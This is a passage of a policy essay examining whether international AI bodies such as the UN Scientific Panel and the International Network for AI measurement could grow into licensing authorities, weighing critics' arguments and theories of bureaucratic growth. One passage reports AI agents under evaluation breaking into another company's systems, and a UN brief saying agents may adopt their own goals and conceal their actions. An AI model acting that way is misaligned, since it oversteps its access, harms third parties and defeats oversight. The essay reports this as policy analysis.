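# Could preparatory international AI bodies grow into binding control over AI development?

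## The AI bodies in question and the powers they have

The if-then stance in AI governance is that states should build the capacity to measure and check AI systems now, and adopt binding rules only if agreed evidence of danger appears. Governments must already agree on what would count as evidence, someone must have a test that produces it, and states need a way to check on one another once a rule exists. All of this can't be arranged in the month a dangerous system appears, so supporters of the stance want institutions in place before any rule is adopted. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in its *Preliminary Report* (2026), calls this timing problem an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers can either decide now on limited scientific evidence or wait for more evidence that may come too late.

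Governments have founded several preparatory international AI bodies since 2023, and critics expect these bodies to gain larger mandates and eventually license AI development. Some of these critics think national governments should make the decisions about AI. Others want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and see any controlling authority as the main danger. How plausible their prediction is depends partly on what the bodies can do today, which is less than a name like "Global Dialogue on AI Governance" suggests.

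### Four terms

A preparatory body is an international body that builds knowledge, test methods or technical capacity for possible later rules but cannot bind states or companies. One example is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which government institutes compare how they test AI models.

Binding control means rules that developers or states must obey, backed by a penalty or the power to stop violators. The US Department of Commerce exercised such control in June 2026, when its export-control directive compelled Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days. According to *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), officials imposed and lifted it at their own discretion, without any statutory process.

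Licensing is a narrower form of binding control that forbids anyone to train or release a model without prior permission. Similarly, in most countries a company cannot sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it. The June 2026 directive was binding control but not licensing, because it shut down existing models and did not require a permit before release.

Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. Under nuclear treaties, inspectors compare the material a state has declared with what they find in its stores. An AI equivalent might check that a data centre is running the work its owner declared, without revealing the model.

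### What each body can do

Four bodies or publications matter most here, along with a line of government-funded research. The table lists their powers as of late 2026.

| | Who pays | Who decides | How long it lasts | Can it demand access to a model? | Can it publish without consent? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Member governments, each for its own institute | The ten members together | Open-ended | No | Joint guidance needs the members' agreement | No |
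| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | Its 40 experts, within a General Assembly mandate | Members serve until 11 February 2029; the Assembly may reconsider the mandate in 2027 | No | Yes | No |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | Two Co-Chairs write the summary; governments negotiate any common understandings | Up to two days a year; same review in 2027 | No | The Co-Chairs' summary only | No |
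| International AI Safety Report | UK government, which commissioned it | The Chair | Planned for 2024, still appearing in 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Publicly funded verification research | Public research funders | Funders choose projects, researchers run them | Until the grant ends | No | Usually, within the grant's terms | No |

### The Network

The Network grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, which governments released at a summit in May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from a Washington think tank, treats that statement as the founding document. Signing it did not guarantee a seat. Germany and Italy had signed, but in September 2024 the US secretaries of commerce and state announced that Kenya would be the final member for the time being. The ten members are the United States, Canada, the United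 Kingdom, France, the European Union, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. They first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as inaugural chair, as ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) records. (It was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.)

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes call themselves "technical organisations" in their mission statement (2024). Neither that text nor the Seoul Statement is a treaty, and neither gives the Network any right against a developer. A member institute that examines the inner workings of a company's model does so under its own country's law or its own arrangement with the company. The funding is also national. The more than $11 million that the U.S. Department of Commerce announced at the launch was for research on synthetic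 content (images, sound and text generated by AI systems), not a budget for the Network.

The Network has so far issued joint statements, run joint tests and given advice on methods. It published its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, about twenty months after its launch. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for someone else. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes guidance on how to define an evaluation's purpose and choose benchmarks to match, keep settings and scoring comparable between testers, draw out a model's best performance, and log and debug a run. The account mentions no pass mark. Evaluators who follow the guidance will get more trustworthy results, but it does not specify what anyone should do with them.

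Individual members published essays alongside it. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about purpose and method while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. The French institute advised evaluators with little time or money to ask first which decision a result will inform, for whom, and what result would change it. UK AISI expects the next round of guidance to focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

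Some of the Network's members are powerful even though the Network itself is weak. The US Department of Commerce, which co-hosted the Network's launch in San Francisco, took two Anthropic models offline nineteen months later. It did so using national export controls, a power that does not come from the Network.

### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created both UN bodies by adopting resolution A/RES/79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus. The Panel's task is to write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". It does this by synthesising and analysing existing research, so it has no mandate to test models, and the resolution does not oblige any company or state to show it anything. The Panel's *FAQ* states that the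 Panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats. The Secretary-General recommended a list, and the Assembly appointed everyone on it over US opposition. Their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to UN Press' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They elected Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa as Co-Chairs.

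The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could not run a licensing authority with its current funding and staff. The resolution gives it no budget line. It asks the Secretary-General to provide support "within existing resources and mandates" and encourages voluntary contributions, which donors must make public. In its first report, the Panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, and says it could not have done its work without them, but it does not disclose the amounts. Tucker and colleagues object to this and to the lack of published declarations of interest, though they stress that they see no evidence of capture. (One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel.) The report names all 21 members of the secretariat, including nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN system,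 three editing and drafting staff from the United Nations University, and two people who handle fundraising and logistics.

Tony Oweke represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he compares control of the Panel with control of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where a plenary of all member states decides the rules of procedure and governments approve the summary for policymakers. The developing countries wanted governments to have at least a limited role of this kind in the AI Panel, but Northern governments refused. Since states could not agree on operating principles, they adopted a vague text that left the Panel to write its own procedures. They did agree to keep the Panel independent of industry, though by Oweke's count four of the 40 experts work mainly for large US technology companies.

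States also tried to protect the Panel from UN influence. Oweke writes that UN agencies compete for mandates as donor money shrinks, and that governments did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office still coordinates the secretariat and supplies nine of its 21 named staff, including the office's head. On paper, the Panel's independence is safeguarded because the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and findings need no UN review or approval.

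In September 2026 the Panel showed that it can publish findings that companies and governments might not want published. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel released its first thematic brief on the incident, in an advance unedited version, as world leaders gathered in New York. The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), names both companies and says that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. Two months earlier, Tucker and colleagues had found it unclear whether states could filter the Panel's output as they do the IPCC's summary. The resolution contains no approval step, and the speed and bluntness of the brief suggest that none exists in practice.

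The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is firmly excluded from covering military AI, but it has discretion over the topics of its briefs, since it decides what is necessary. In its first report, the Panel kept to the military exclusion and interpreted it broadly enough to leave out chemical and biological misuse wherever that touches the military domain. Its September brief raises the possibility that keeping AI safe is becoming a question of collective security, and not only of how companies govern themselves, which comes close to the limit of a civilian mandate. The FAQ calls the Panel an "early-warning system", a phrase that the resolution does not contain. Neither wording gives the Panel any power. The Panel leaves it to governments to initiate new duties, saying it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States."

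The Global Dialogue is weaker still. It is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that lasts up to two days and ends in a summary by its Co-Chairs. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second session is due in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report*. States deliberately gave it a smaller role than a UN advisory body had proposed. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts that in 2024 the advisory body recommended a policy dialogue that would work towards a multilateral framework for governing AI. The resolution instead sets up "a platform to discuss international cooperation".

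One clause goes further and requires the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". These will feed into a 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. At that review, the UN General Assembly "may" decide whether the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Because that decision is optional, this is not a sunset clause, which would end both bodies unless states renewed them. The Assembly did not say what happens if it makes no decision. The FAQ already calls the Panel a "standing" mechanism.

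### The International AI Safety Report and verification research

The International AI Safety Report is a publication with a small supporting organization. The UK government commissioned it after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN Panel, has chaired it. Its founding rules, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the Chair the final say over scope, authors and wording. An Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees from the countries at the summit, plus a nominee from the UN, comments on drafts. An adviser who still disagrees at the end can have this noted in a footnote or an appendix but cannot block publication. The rules also forbid policy recommendations.

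Those rules covered a single report in two instalments, both due in 2024, and the secretariat was only to "explore options" for continuing. An update followed in 2025 and a new edition in 2026, and the UN Panel cites both. The project has outlived its first timetable by two years and still cannot require anyone to do anything. This is some evidence against critics who treat long life as a sign of growing power, though two years is a short test.

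In publicly funded verification research, a government funder pays university groups, institutes or companies to develop ways of checking claims about AI, such as a chip that can report how much computation it has done without revealing what it computed. This research is not a body and has no single founding text. The researchers have no right to enter a data centre and rely on whatever access its owner grants, but people with far more authority can later use the tools they develop.

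### Four routes from preparation to control

None of these bodies can stop a release, so critics have to explain how one of them could lead to binding control. They could point to four routes, each depending on a different actor.

Preparatory AI bodies could lead to binding control in four ways. The first is mission creep, in which the body expands its own role beyond what its members gave it. The second is hardening, in which the body stays the same size but its voluntary standards become compulsory when a regulator cites them, a large buyer demands them, or a court treats departure from them as negligence. The third is a deliberate upgrade, in which member states openly give the body more power by treaty, resolution or vote. In the fourth, the body's tools make control easier for someone else, such as a national government that already has the legal power to restrict AI but has lacked a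 practical way to check who is complying. This requires no change in the body and no new standard.

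## The argument that preparation leads to control

Critics of preparatory bodies rarely spell out how a panel that writes reports would come to license AI models. They tend to describe the end point, control by an international bureaucracy, and treat the growth in between as obvious. Laid out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. A preparatory body gains staff, money and expertise that depend on its survival.
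2. The body or its allies seek a larger mandate.
3. Member states cannot or will not stop this.
4. The larger role ends in a rule that developers need permission to train or release a model.
5. Such a rule is worse than the risks it addresses.

Each of the first four premises depends on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. A critic who gives each one an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at a 41 per cent chance of licensing. At 50 per cent each, the figure is about 6 per cent. A critic could still oppose the body at 6 per cent, because a small chance of a very large harm can outweigh the benefits of preparing. But that objection depends mostly on premise 5, which belongs to a separate dispute about how much harm control would do.

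Premise 3 contains two claims, that states cannot stop the body and that they will not. If they cannot, the governments that created the body have lost control of it. If states could stop it but choose not to, they have consented to its growth, and the critic has to explain what is wrong with that. One possible answer is that a majority of states can consent over the objection of a minority.

Hardening and a national government's use of a body's tools do not depend on premises 1 to 3, because neither requires a body to grow. Refuting those premises would therefore answer the charge of mission creep but would not rule out either of these routes to control.

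### A national licensing agency as a test case

Sovereignty-first critics want decisions about AI left to national governments, while accelerationist critics put fast development first. The two groups often use the same language about bureaucracy and central control.

Suppose the US Congress created a federal agency, with no foreign involvement, that had to approve every large model before release. Someone with the sovereignty-first view might think the agency a bad idea but could not object to it on sovereignty grounds. An accelerationist would object to it about as strongly as to a UN licence, and perhaps more so, because the US government can enforce its rules against the leading companies.

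| Premise | What a sovereignty-first critic needs | What an accelerationist needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The body acquires an interest in surviving | Useful, as a reason why it might escape its members | Useful, and equally true of national agencies |
| 2. It or its allies seek more | Needed | Needed |
| 3. States cannot or will not stop it | Needed, at least for the critic's own state | Needed, in either form |
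| 4. The growth ends in licensing | Not needed, since any binding international rule is enough | Needed, or some other brake on development |
| 5. Control is worse than the risks | Only that the decision belongs to the nation | That slowing AI costs more than the dangers it averts |

The Trump administration faced a version of this choice in the summer of 2026. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reported that officials were urging other countries to hold off on regulating AI while they debated a new regulatory body at home. They were considering one like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. The White House had also finished, but not published, a framework for reviewing some frontier models before deployment.

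David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump on AI, told G20 ministers that he opposed any new AI regulator because "a thicket of laws" already applied. His objection applies equally to an agency in Washington and one in Geneva. Officials who favour the FINRA-like body disagree with him but can still reject global governance without contradicting themselves, as could the Commerce Department when it took two Anthropic models offline in June.

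### What US officials object to

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a UN Security Council debate on 24 September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to control AI centrally or govern it worldwide, as quoted in Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*. He came closer to an argument elsewhere in the speech, saying that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and increases the danger of people using AI for "tyranny and conquest", according to the transcript of the UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said hold back progress.

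Premise 5 depends heavily on that last remark. If AI poses no large-scale danger, almost any form of control will do more harm than good. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* makes this connection and also notes a commercial motive. The administration's executive order on AI exports aims for worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models. Washington therefore wants other countries to follow common practices, but only if those practices are American.

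US diplomats repeated the position a month later in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Their *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) calls UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive" and says AI governance must respect national sovereignty.

Kratsios (2026) went further in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi in February. He complained that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", and argued that obsessions with risk become "excuses for bureaucratic management and centralization". This is the closest he came to premises 2 and 4, since it implies that people who start by talking about safety end up managing the industry. He named no international body that had made that shift.

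His one historical example was nuclear power, which he described as "abandoned and left unrealized" for decades. It is relevant to premise 5 because people failed to use a useful technology. It gives little support to the claim that international bodies grow into licensing authorities, because national regulators license reactors and the International Atomic Energy Agency does not. If licensing held nuclear power back, the example counts at least as much against a licensing agency in Washington as against an international one.

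In the same speech, Kratsios said AI governance "must be local" and supported a national policy framework covering children, censorship, intellectual property and workers. He also favoured regulating AI by sector and by use. His stated position rests mostly on sovereignty, though he also gives accelerationist reasons. Supporters of international rules appeal to sovereignty too. At the Security Council debate, Yoshua Bengio, who has since become a Co-Chair of the UN Panel, warned governments not to cede national sovereignty to AI companies or their models.

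### The vote on the UN Panel

On 12 February 2026, six months after the General Assembly had created the Panel by consensus, the US representative asked for a recorded vote on appointing its 40 experts. According to UN Press, she called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

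The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine's delegation abstained because it objected to the Russian expert on the list, not because of UN overreach.

A charge of overreach concerns what the UN has already done, so it does not depend on the premises about growth. The representative went beyond that charge when she urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" AI. The Panel has no power to regulate, and she did not explain how it would gain that power.

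Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) names her as Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission, and reports her further reason, that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. A group of allies would largely address this worry about who would run the body, and Lovelace said the administration would support "like-minded nations working together". The International Network described earlier, which includes the United States and excludes China and Russia, is roughly that kind of group.

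### Trump's speeches and Helberg's exception

At the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump himself rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and promised not to stifle its growth, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The word "scheme" implies that somebody is planning the control. On that view, premise 1 hardly matters, because the body would grow by design whatever its staff wanted.

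On 19 November Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he has also warned such governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. In the Shenzhen speech he said AI had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management, and in September he had said the Department of Justice would watch AI closely. He seems to accept some oversight as long as Americans carry it out, which again puts him nearer the sovereignty-first view than his language about growth suggests.

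Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, takes a narrower position. He told an Atlantic Council audience in June 2026 that the White House "is highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cybersecurity threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He said officials were discussing this with partners and had not settled on a course, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

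If every joint effort tended towards control, Helberg's exception, coordination on deepfakes, would be risky too. His position makes more sense if the danger comes from a standing organisation with a general remit, and governments can avoid it by cooperating on one named harm at a time. A critic who accepts this can object to particular designs but not to all preparatory work.

Nextgov also quotes the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which makes one of the few factual claims in the official case, that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. That would be evidence of outsiders capturing a standards process, but not of the process expanding into areas its members had excluded.

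### The American request at the G20

In September 2026 the United States tried to turn its objection into a common policy. Technology ministers from the G20, a group of major economies, were meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. A White House official said Washington would press members not to set up new regulatory organisations to oversee AI development, according to a Reuters report in Geo News, *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, points out that this request was about whether to create bodies that could write rules, not about what the rules should contain.

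The official did not limit the request to international bodies, so read literally, it would also cover a Canadian or Brazilian AI regulator answerable only to its own parliament. Asking other governments not to build such agencies is hard to reconcile with respect for sovereignty, but it is consistent with wanting to accelerate AI development. Canada's delegation instead wanted countries to balance innovation with "public trust and safety".

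The ministers reached consensus on 2 September, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "no small feat" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). They adopted a general statement and a set of policy principles, neither of which contains a promise not to create new AI bodies.

The American side got some of what it wanted. The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) tells governments to rely on existing sector rules where they can, keep new regulation for gaps, and count the opportunity cost of delayed adoption. It also describes international cooperation as voluntary. The ministers wrote that members should preserve national sovereignty over emerging technologies "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". That last clause leaves room for the UN Panel and the Dialogue. The Innovation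 Ministerial Statement of the G20 (2026) even encourages members to "advance measurement science for AI", which is close to the International Network's purpose.

The leaders have not yet decided what to do with this language. They meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026). On 4 December a Russian ambassador said negotiators still disagreed over some sections of the draft declaration (RIA Novosti, *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД*, 2026).

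*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement. The G20 may therefore host negotiations on something larger within a year of the American request. Stan also observes, against Washington's position, that although the G20 can't compel anyone, national governments cite its wording when they act at home. American officials spent three months bargaining over non-binding language, so they evidently thought it mattered.

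### Thierer's free-market case

Free-market writers give fuller reasons than the officials do. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the free-market think tank R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) calls a global regulatory authority "both unwise and unlikely to work". These two objections have different consequences for the five premises.

The "unwise" half supports premise 5. Thierer wants the default to be "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to develop AI without first proving it safe. If developers must get approval first, he argues, the public loses products, jobs and growth, and engineers lose what they would have learned by trial and error. He cites the historical claim that regulation stopped this learning in American nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. Like Kratsios's nuclear example, these are cases of a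 country regulating its own industry.

The "unlikely to work" half of Thierer's argument is in tension with the fear that international bodies will grow. He argues that most nations would never give up AI capabilities while their adversaries build them. Inspectors can track uranium and centrifuges because these are scarce and have few uses, whereas data and computing power are common and have many legitimate uses. He also doubts that governments could agree on which harms to regulate. Americans could not agree on what counted as disinformation when the Biden administration tried to create a Disinformation Governance Board in 2022, and he expects such disputes to be worse between countries.

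If he is right, member states will stop a preparatory body long before it can license anything, and premise 3 fails. A critic could hold both views by arguing that an international regime might bind the countries that obey it and leave their rivals free, slowing American companies without making anyone safer. But such a partial and ineffective regime would fall well short of worldwide control over AI.

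Part of Thierer's case is also out of date. He pointed out that people could do AI research at home on consumer hardware. That is still true of small models, but frontier development now depends on enormous data centres. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Facilities on that scale are easier to find than a home computer, so control is more feasible than Thierer thought, and premise 4 is somewhat more plausible.

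Thierer does recommend some forms of international work, including constant communication between governments and developers, agreements among small groups of countries, and "soft law", his term for informal rules, norms and agreements. He accepts that precautionary rules may be necessary for police use of facial recognition and for autonomous weapons. The International Network's joint guidance on testing would fit his recommendations quite well. But his enthusiasm for soft law leaves open the possibility that informal rules harden into binding ones.

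### Andreessen's accelerationist case

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, is less interested in coordination. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argues that governments should let AI companies build as fast and aggressively as they can. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from the same year, gives an extreme version of premise 5. It claims that slowing AI causes deaths, and it calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. On this view, licensing AI does the same damage whether Congress or the UN issues the licences.

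Andreessen also explains how such a body could gain power, which most of the officials do not. He borrows an idea from the economics of regulation, the alliance of "Baptists and bootleggers" under alcohol prohibition. The Baptists sincerely wanted a ban, and the bootleggers made money from it. In his account, the Baptists are people who fear AI, and the bootleggers are large companies that would like protection from competitors. This bears on premise 2 because it explains who a body's allies might be and why they would want it to have more power.

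He also makes a slippery-slope argument that once a system exists to restrict the worst content AI models may produce, agencies and pressure groups will demand that it restrict more and more. His precedent is social media moderation, a real case that readers can examine. But that case involves companies' own rules and domestic politics, so it gives little guidance on how an international panel without enforcement powers would behave.

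### Evidence for each step of growth

None of these critics gives much evidence for premise 1. They refer to bureaucracy in general and offer no figures on the AI bodies' staff or budgets. The UN Panel's secretariat has 21 named members and no budget line of its own, so it has little to defend. Theories of bureaucratic growth might support the premise, but they need testing against bodies with a longer history.

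Premise 2 has better support, mostly from the public statements of people the critics oppose. At the Security Council in 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks", though most of the details he gave were about military uses. Panama's foreign minister wanted an international regulatory framework for the development and deployment of AI. Bengio told the Council that he supported international red lines and that countries would need verification technology before they could trust one another's promises. On the day of the Panel vote, Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, recalled the bloc's demand for "comprehensive international frameworks". A year after his Council speech, Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk.

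Critics are therefore right that influential people want more than reports. But all of these people openly asked governments to act, which is how a deliberate upgrade begins, so their requests are weak evidence for mission creep.

The 117–2 vote is the critics' best evidence for premise 3, because the United States, home to the leading AI companies, objected and lost. But the vote only appointed people to write reports. The same majority could not have imposed a licence on an American company, because the General Assembly cannot make binding law for companies and the United States can refuse to join a treaty. The United States can also resist in other ways. Nextgov notes that Trump has directed officials to withdraw from several global bodies and cut funding for others.

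Other powerful states are wary too. Russia's representative told the Security Council that AI as a general subject did not obviously fall within the Council's mandate, and complained that Western states were over-represented there. Lovelace feared authoritarian influence. Governments that distrust each other this much will struggle to agree on a strong regulator, even though China says it wants the UN to play a central role in governing AI.

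People have proposed the idea in Premise 4. Thierer's study quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman saying in 2023 that the world probably needs a "global regulatory body", and mentions proposals to cap the size of models that companies can build without prior approval. The officials have not explained how the existing bodies would lead to such a rule. In 2026, Guterres asked countries to share information about safety risks and build a common framework for managing them, which is still far less than asking any company to seek permission.

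## Mission creep: when a body enlarges its own role

The critics of preparatory AI bodies say little about why the people inside such a body would want it to grow, or why governments would let it. Economists and political scientists have studied both questions since the 1970s, mostly in UN agencies and the large international lenders. Their findings are relevant to premises 1 to 3 of the critics' argument: a body acquires an interest in surviving, its staff or allies seek a larger mandate, and member states cannot or will not stop them.

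Mission creep is driven by the body itself, unlike a deliberate upgrade by its members. Asking who acted first and whether the members could have refused helps to tell the two apart. If the staff of an AI testing network started publishing pass marks for models and governments learned of it from the press, that would be mission creep. If the staff lobbied for pass marks and ministers then voted for them, it would be a deliberate upgrade, because the ministers could have said no even though the idea came from the staff.

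Many real cases fall between mission creep and a deliberate upgrade. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble, but its staff have also taken up climate, health and gender because, they say, these affect the wider economy. In 2023 Jay Shambaugh, a US Treasury official in an administration that favoured climate cooperation, said the IMF "should not be experts on climate issues". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised the IMF more forcefully in 2025. *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu 2026) treats such complaints as signs that staff had gone further than the IMF's most powerful member wanted. Yet the IMF's executive board, which represents member governments, approved a trust for climate and health lending in 2022, so that part of the growth was a deliberate upgrade, regardless of who first proposed it.

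### Niskanen's budget-seeking bureau

The American economist William Niskanen set out the best-known theory of bureaucratic growth in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget, because salary, staff and prestige tend to rise with it. The politicians who fund the bureau know what its work is worth to them, but only the bureau knows what the work costs. Its head can therefore make them a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

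For example, governments might pay an office to write technical reports. The first report is worth $95,000 to them, and each further report is worth $10,000 less than the one before. Every report costs $60,000. The governments do best with four reports, since the fifth is worth only $55,000. But eight reports are worth $480,000 in total, which is also what they cost. An office head who wants the biggest budget offers eight reports or none. The governments can't see the true cost and are no worse off than with no reports, so they accept. The office then produces twice as many reports as its funders should want, which is the best-known result of Niskanen's model.

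The model explains why a body would do too much of its existing work. It explains a wider mandate only if new tasks are also a good way to justify new money. That is plausible, but officials do not always want their organization to expand. Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, call Niskanen's hypothesis "rather battered" and point out that many NATO officials opposed the alliance's expansion in the 1990s.

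The theory predicts very little growth for the International Network, which has no budget for an official to enlarge. National institutes pay and promote the people who do its work, so any who seek bigger budgets will try to enlarge their own institute, in London or Tokyo for example. The prediction would change if the members set up a permanent secretariat with its own money. The UN Panel is a little closer to that position, since it has a secretariat and relies on donations.

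### Members who cannot fully watch

Niskanen's bureau answers to one funder, whereas an international body may answer to nearly two hundred member states. The principal-agent account deals with this difference. A principal hands over a task, and an agent carries it out. Roland Vaubel, a German economist, applied the idea to international organisations in the 1980s, and the political scientists Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney developed it in the 2000s.

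Governments delegate work to an international body because its staff have time and expertise that governments lack. But the same expertise makes it hard for governments to judge whether the staff are doing what they were asked to do. If the staff's aims differ from those of the member governments, the staff can pursue their own until someone notices and thinks it worth acting. Political scientists call this agency slack.

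The gap should widen as membership grows, for reasons given in *Staff Growth in International Organizations* (2003), a working paper by Vaubel, Axel Dreher and Uğurlu Soylu. Each member pays a smaller share of the bill and so gains less from finding waste. Anyone who does find it has to persuade more governments to act together. Voters have even less control over the body, because they must first control their own government, which must then control the body.

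Disagreement among members could either limit mission creep or make it easier. Divided governments may delegate less because they don't trust each other's aims. But the staff may also play one group against another, knowing that the members will never agree on a punishment. The working paper cites scholars on both sides.

According to Heldt et al. (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, governments strengthened oversight of international bodies partly because they thought some had overstepped their mandates. It is less clear that oversight keeps staff in line. *More control-less agency slack?* compares eight major organisations and finds that staff did not necessarily defy members when control was weak or obey them when it was tight. The staff's own goals also seem to matter, and Barnett and Finnemore object that principal-agent theory has to assume what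 those goals are before it can make predictions.

The Network gives its staff few of these opportunities. It has only ten members, each government employs its own representatives, and joint guidance needs the members' agreement. Technical officials from the ten countries could still agree among themselves on something that no minister has looked at, but a minister who disliked it could reverse it fairly easily by instructing one institute to withdraw its support. The theory fits the UN bodies better because they have many members and a shared secretariat.

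### Expertise and a sense of mission

In 1999, Barnett and Finnemore explained the growth of international bodies without assuming that officials are greedy. They start from Max Weber's point that people defer to officials who apply impersonal rules and know more than they do. International staff have both kinds of authority, and much of it comes from appearing neutral. This authority lets them influence governments by deciding how to classify a problem, what its central terms mean and what counts as good practice.

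An international body's role can grow because its officials take their job seriously. In Barnett and Finnemore's example, officials who train a police force soon find that it needs competent judges and prisons, that the judges need trained lawyers, and that the lawyers need a code of law. Each step seems necessary to finish the last, so officials who weren't seeking a bigger budget end up helping to rebuild a legal system.

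New definitions can have the same effect. In the 1990s, staff at several bodies argued that "security" should cover threats to individuals, including poverty and environmental damage, as well as invasion. Barnett and Finnemore argue that this made intervention in poorer countries easier to justify. The UN Panel's September brief on AI agents similarly raised the possibility that AI safety is becoming a matter of collective security. But a new definition does not lead to intervention by itself. In the case of apartheid South Africa, which Barnett and Finnemore cite, it was the Security Council, where states vote, that classified human rights abuses as a threat to security.

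Mission creep is the only one of the theories that predicts much growth for the Network, and it predicts growth in influence but not in staff. Whoever defines what counts as a sound evaluation of an AI model affects what regulators and buyers will later ask for. If regulators and buyers made that definition compulsory, that would be hardening rather than mission creep, because the Network would not have exceeded its mandate.

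The theory is hard to test, however. Barnett and Finnemore say that their kind of explanation cannot produce laws of the form "if X happens, Y must follow". Their examples come from bodies with large field operations or a lot of money, such as the UN refugee agency and the World Bank. A group of testers who meet a few times a year may never develop the shared culture the theory depends on.

### Staff follow the strongest member

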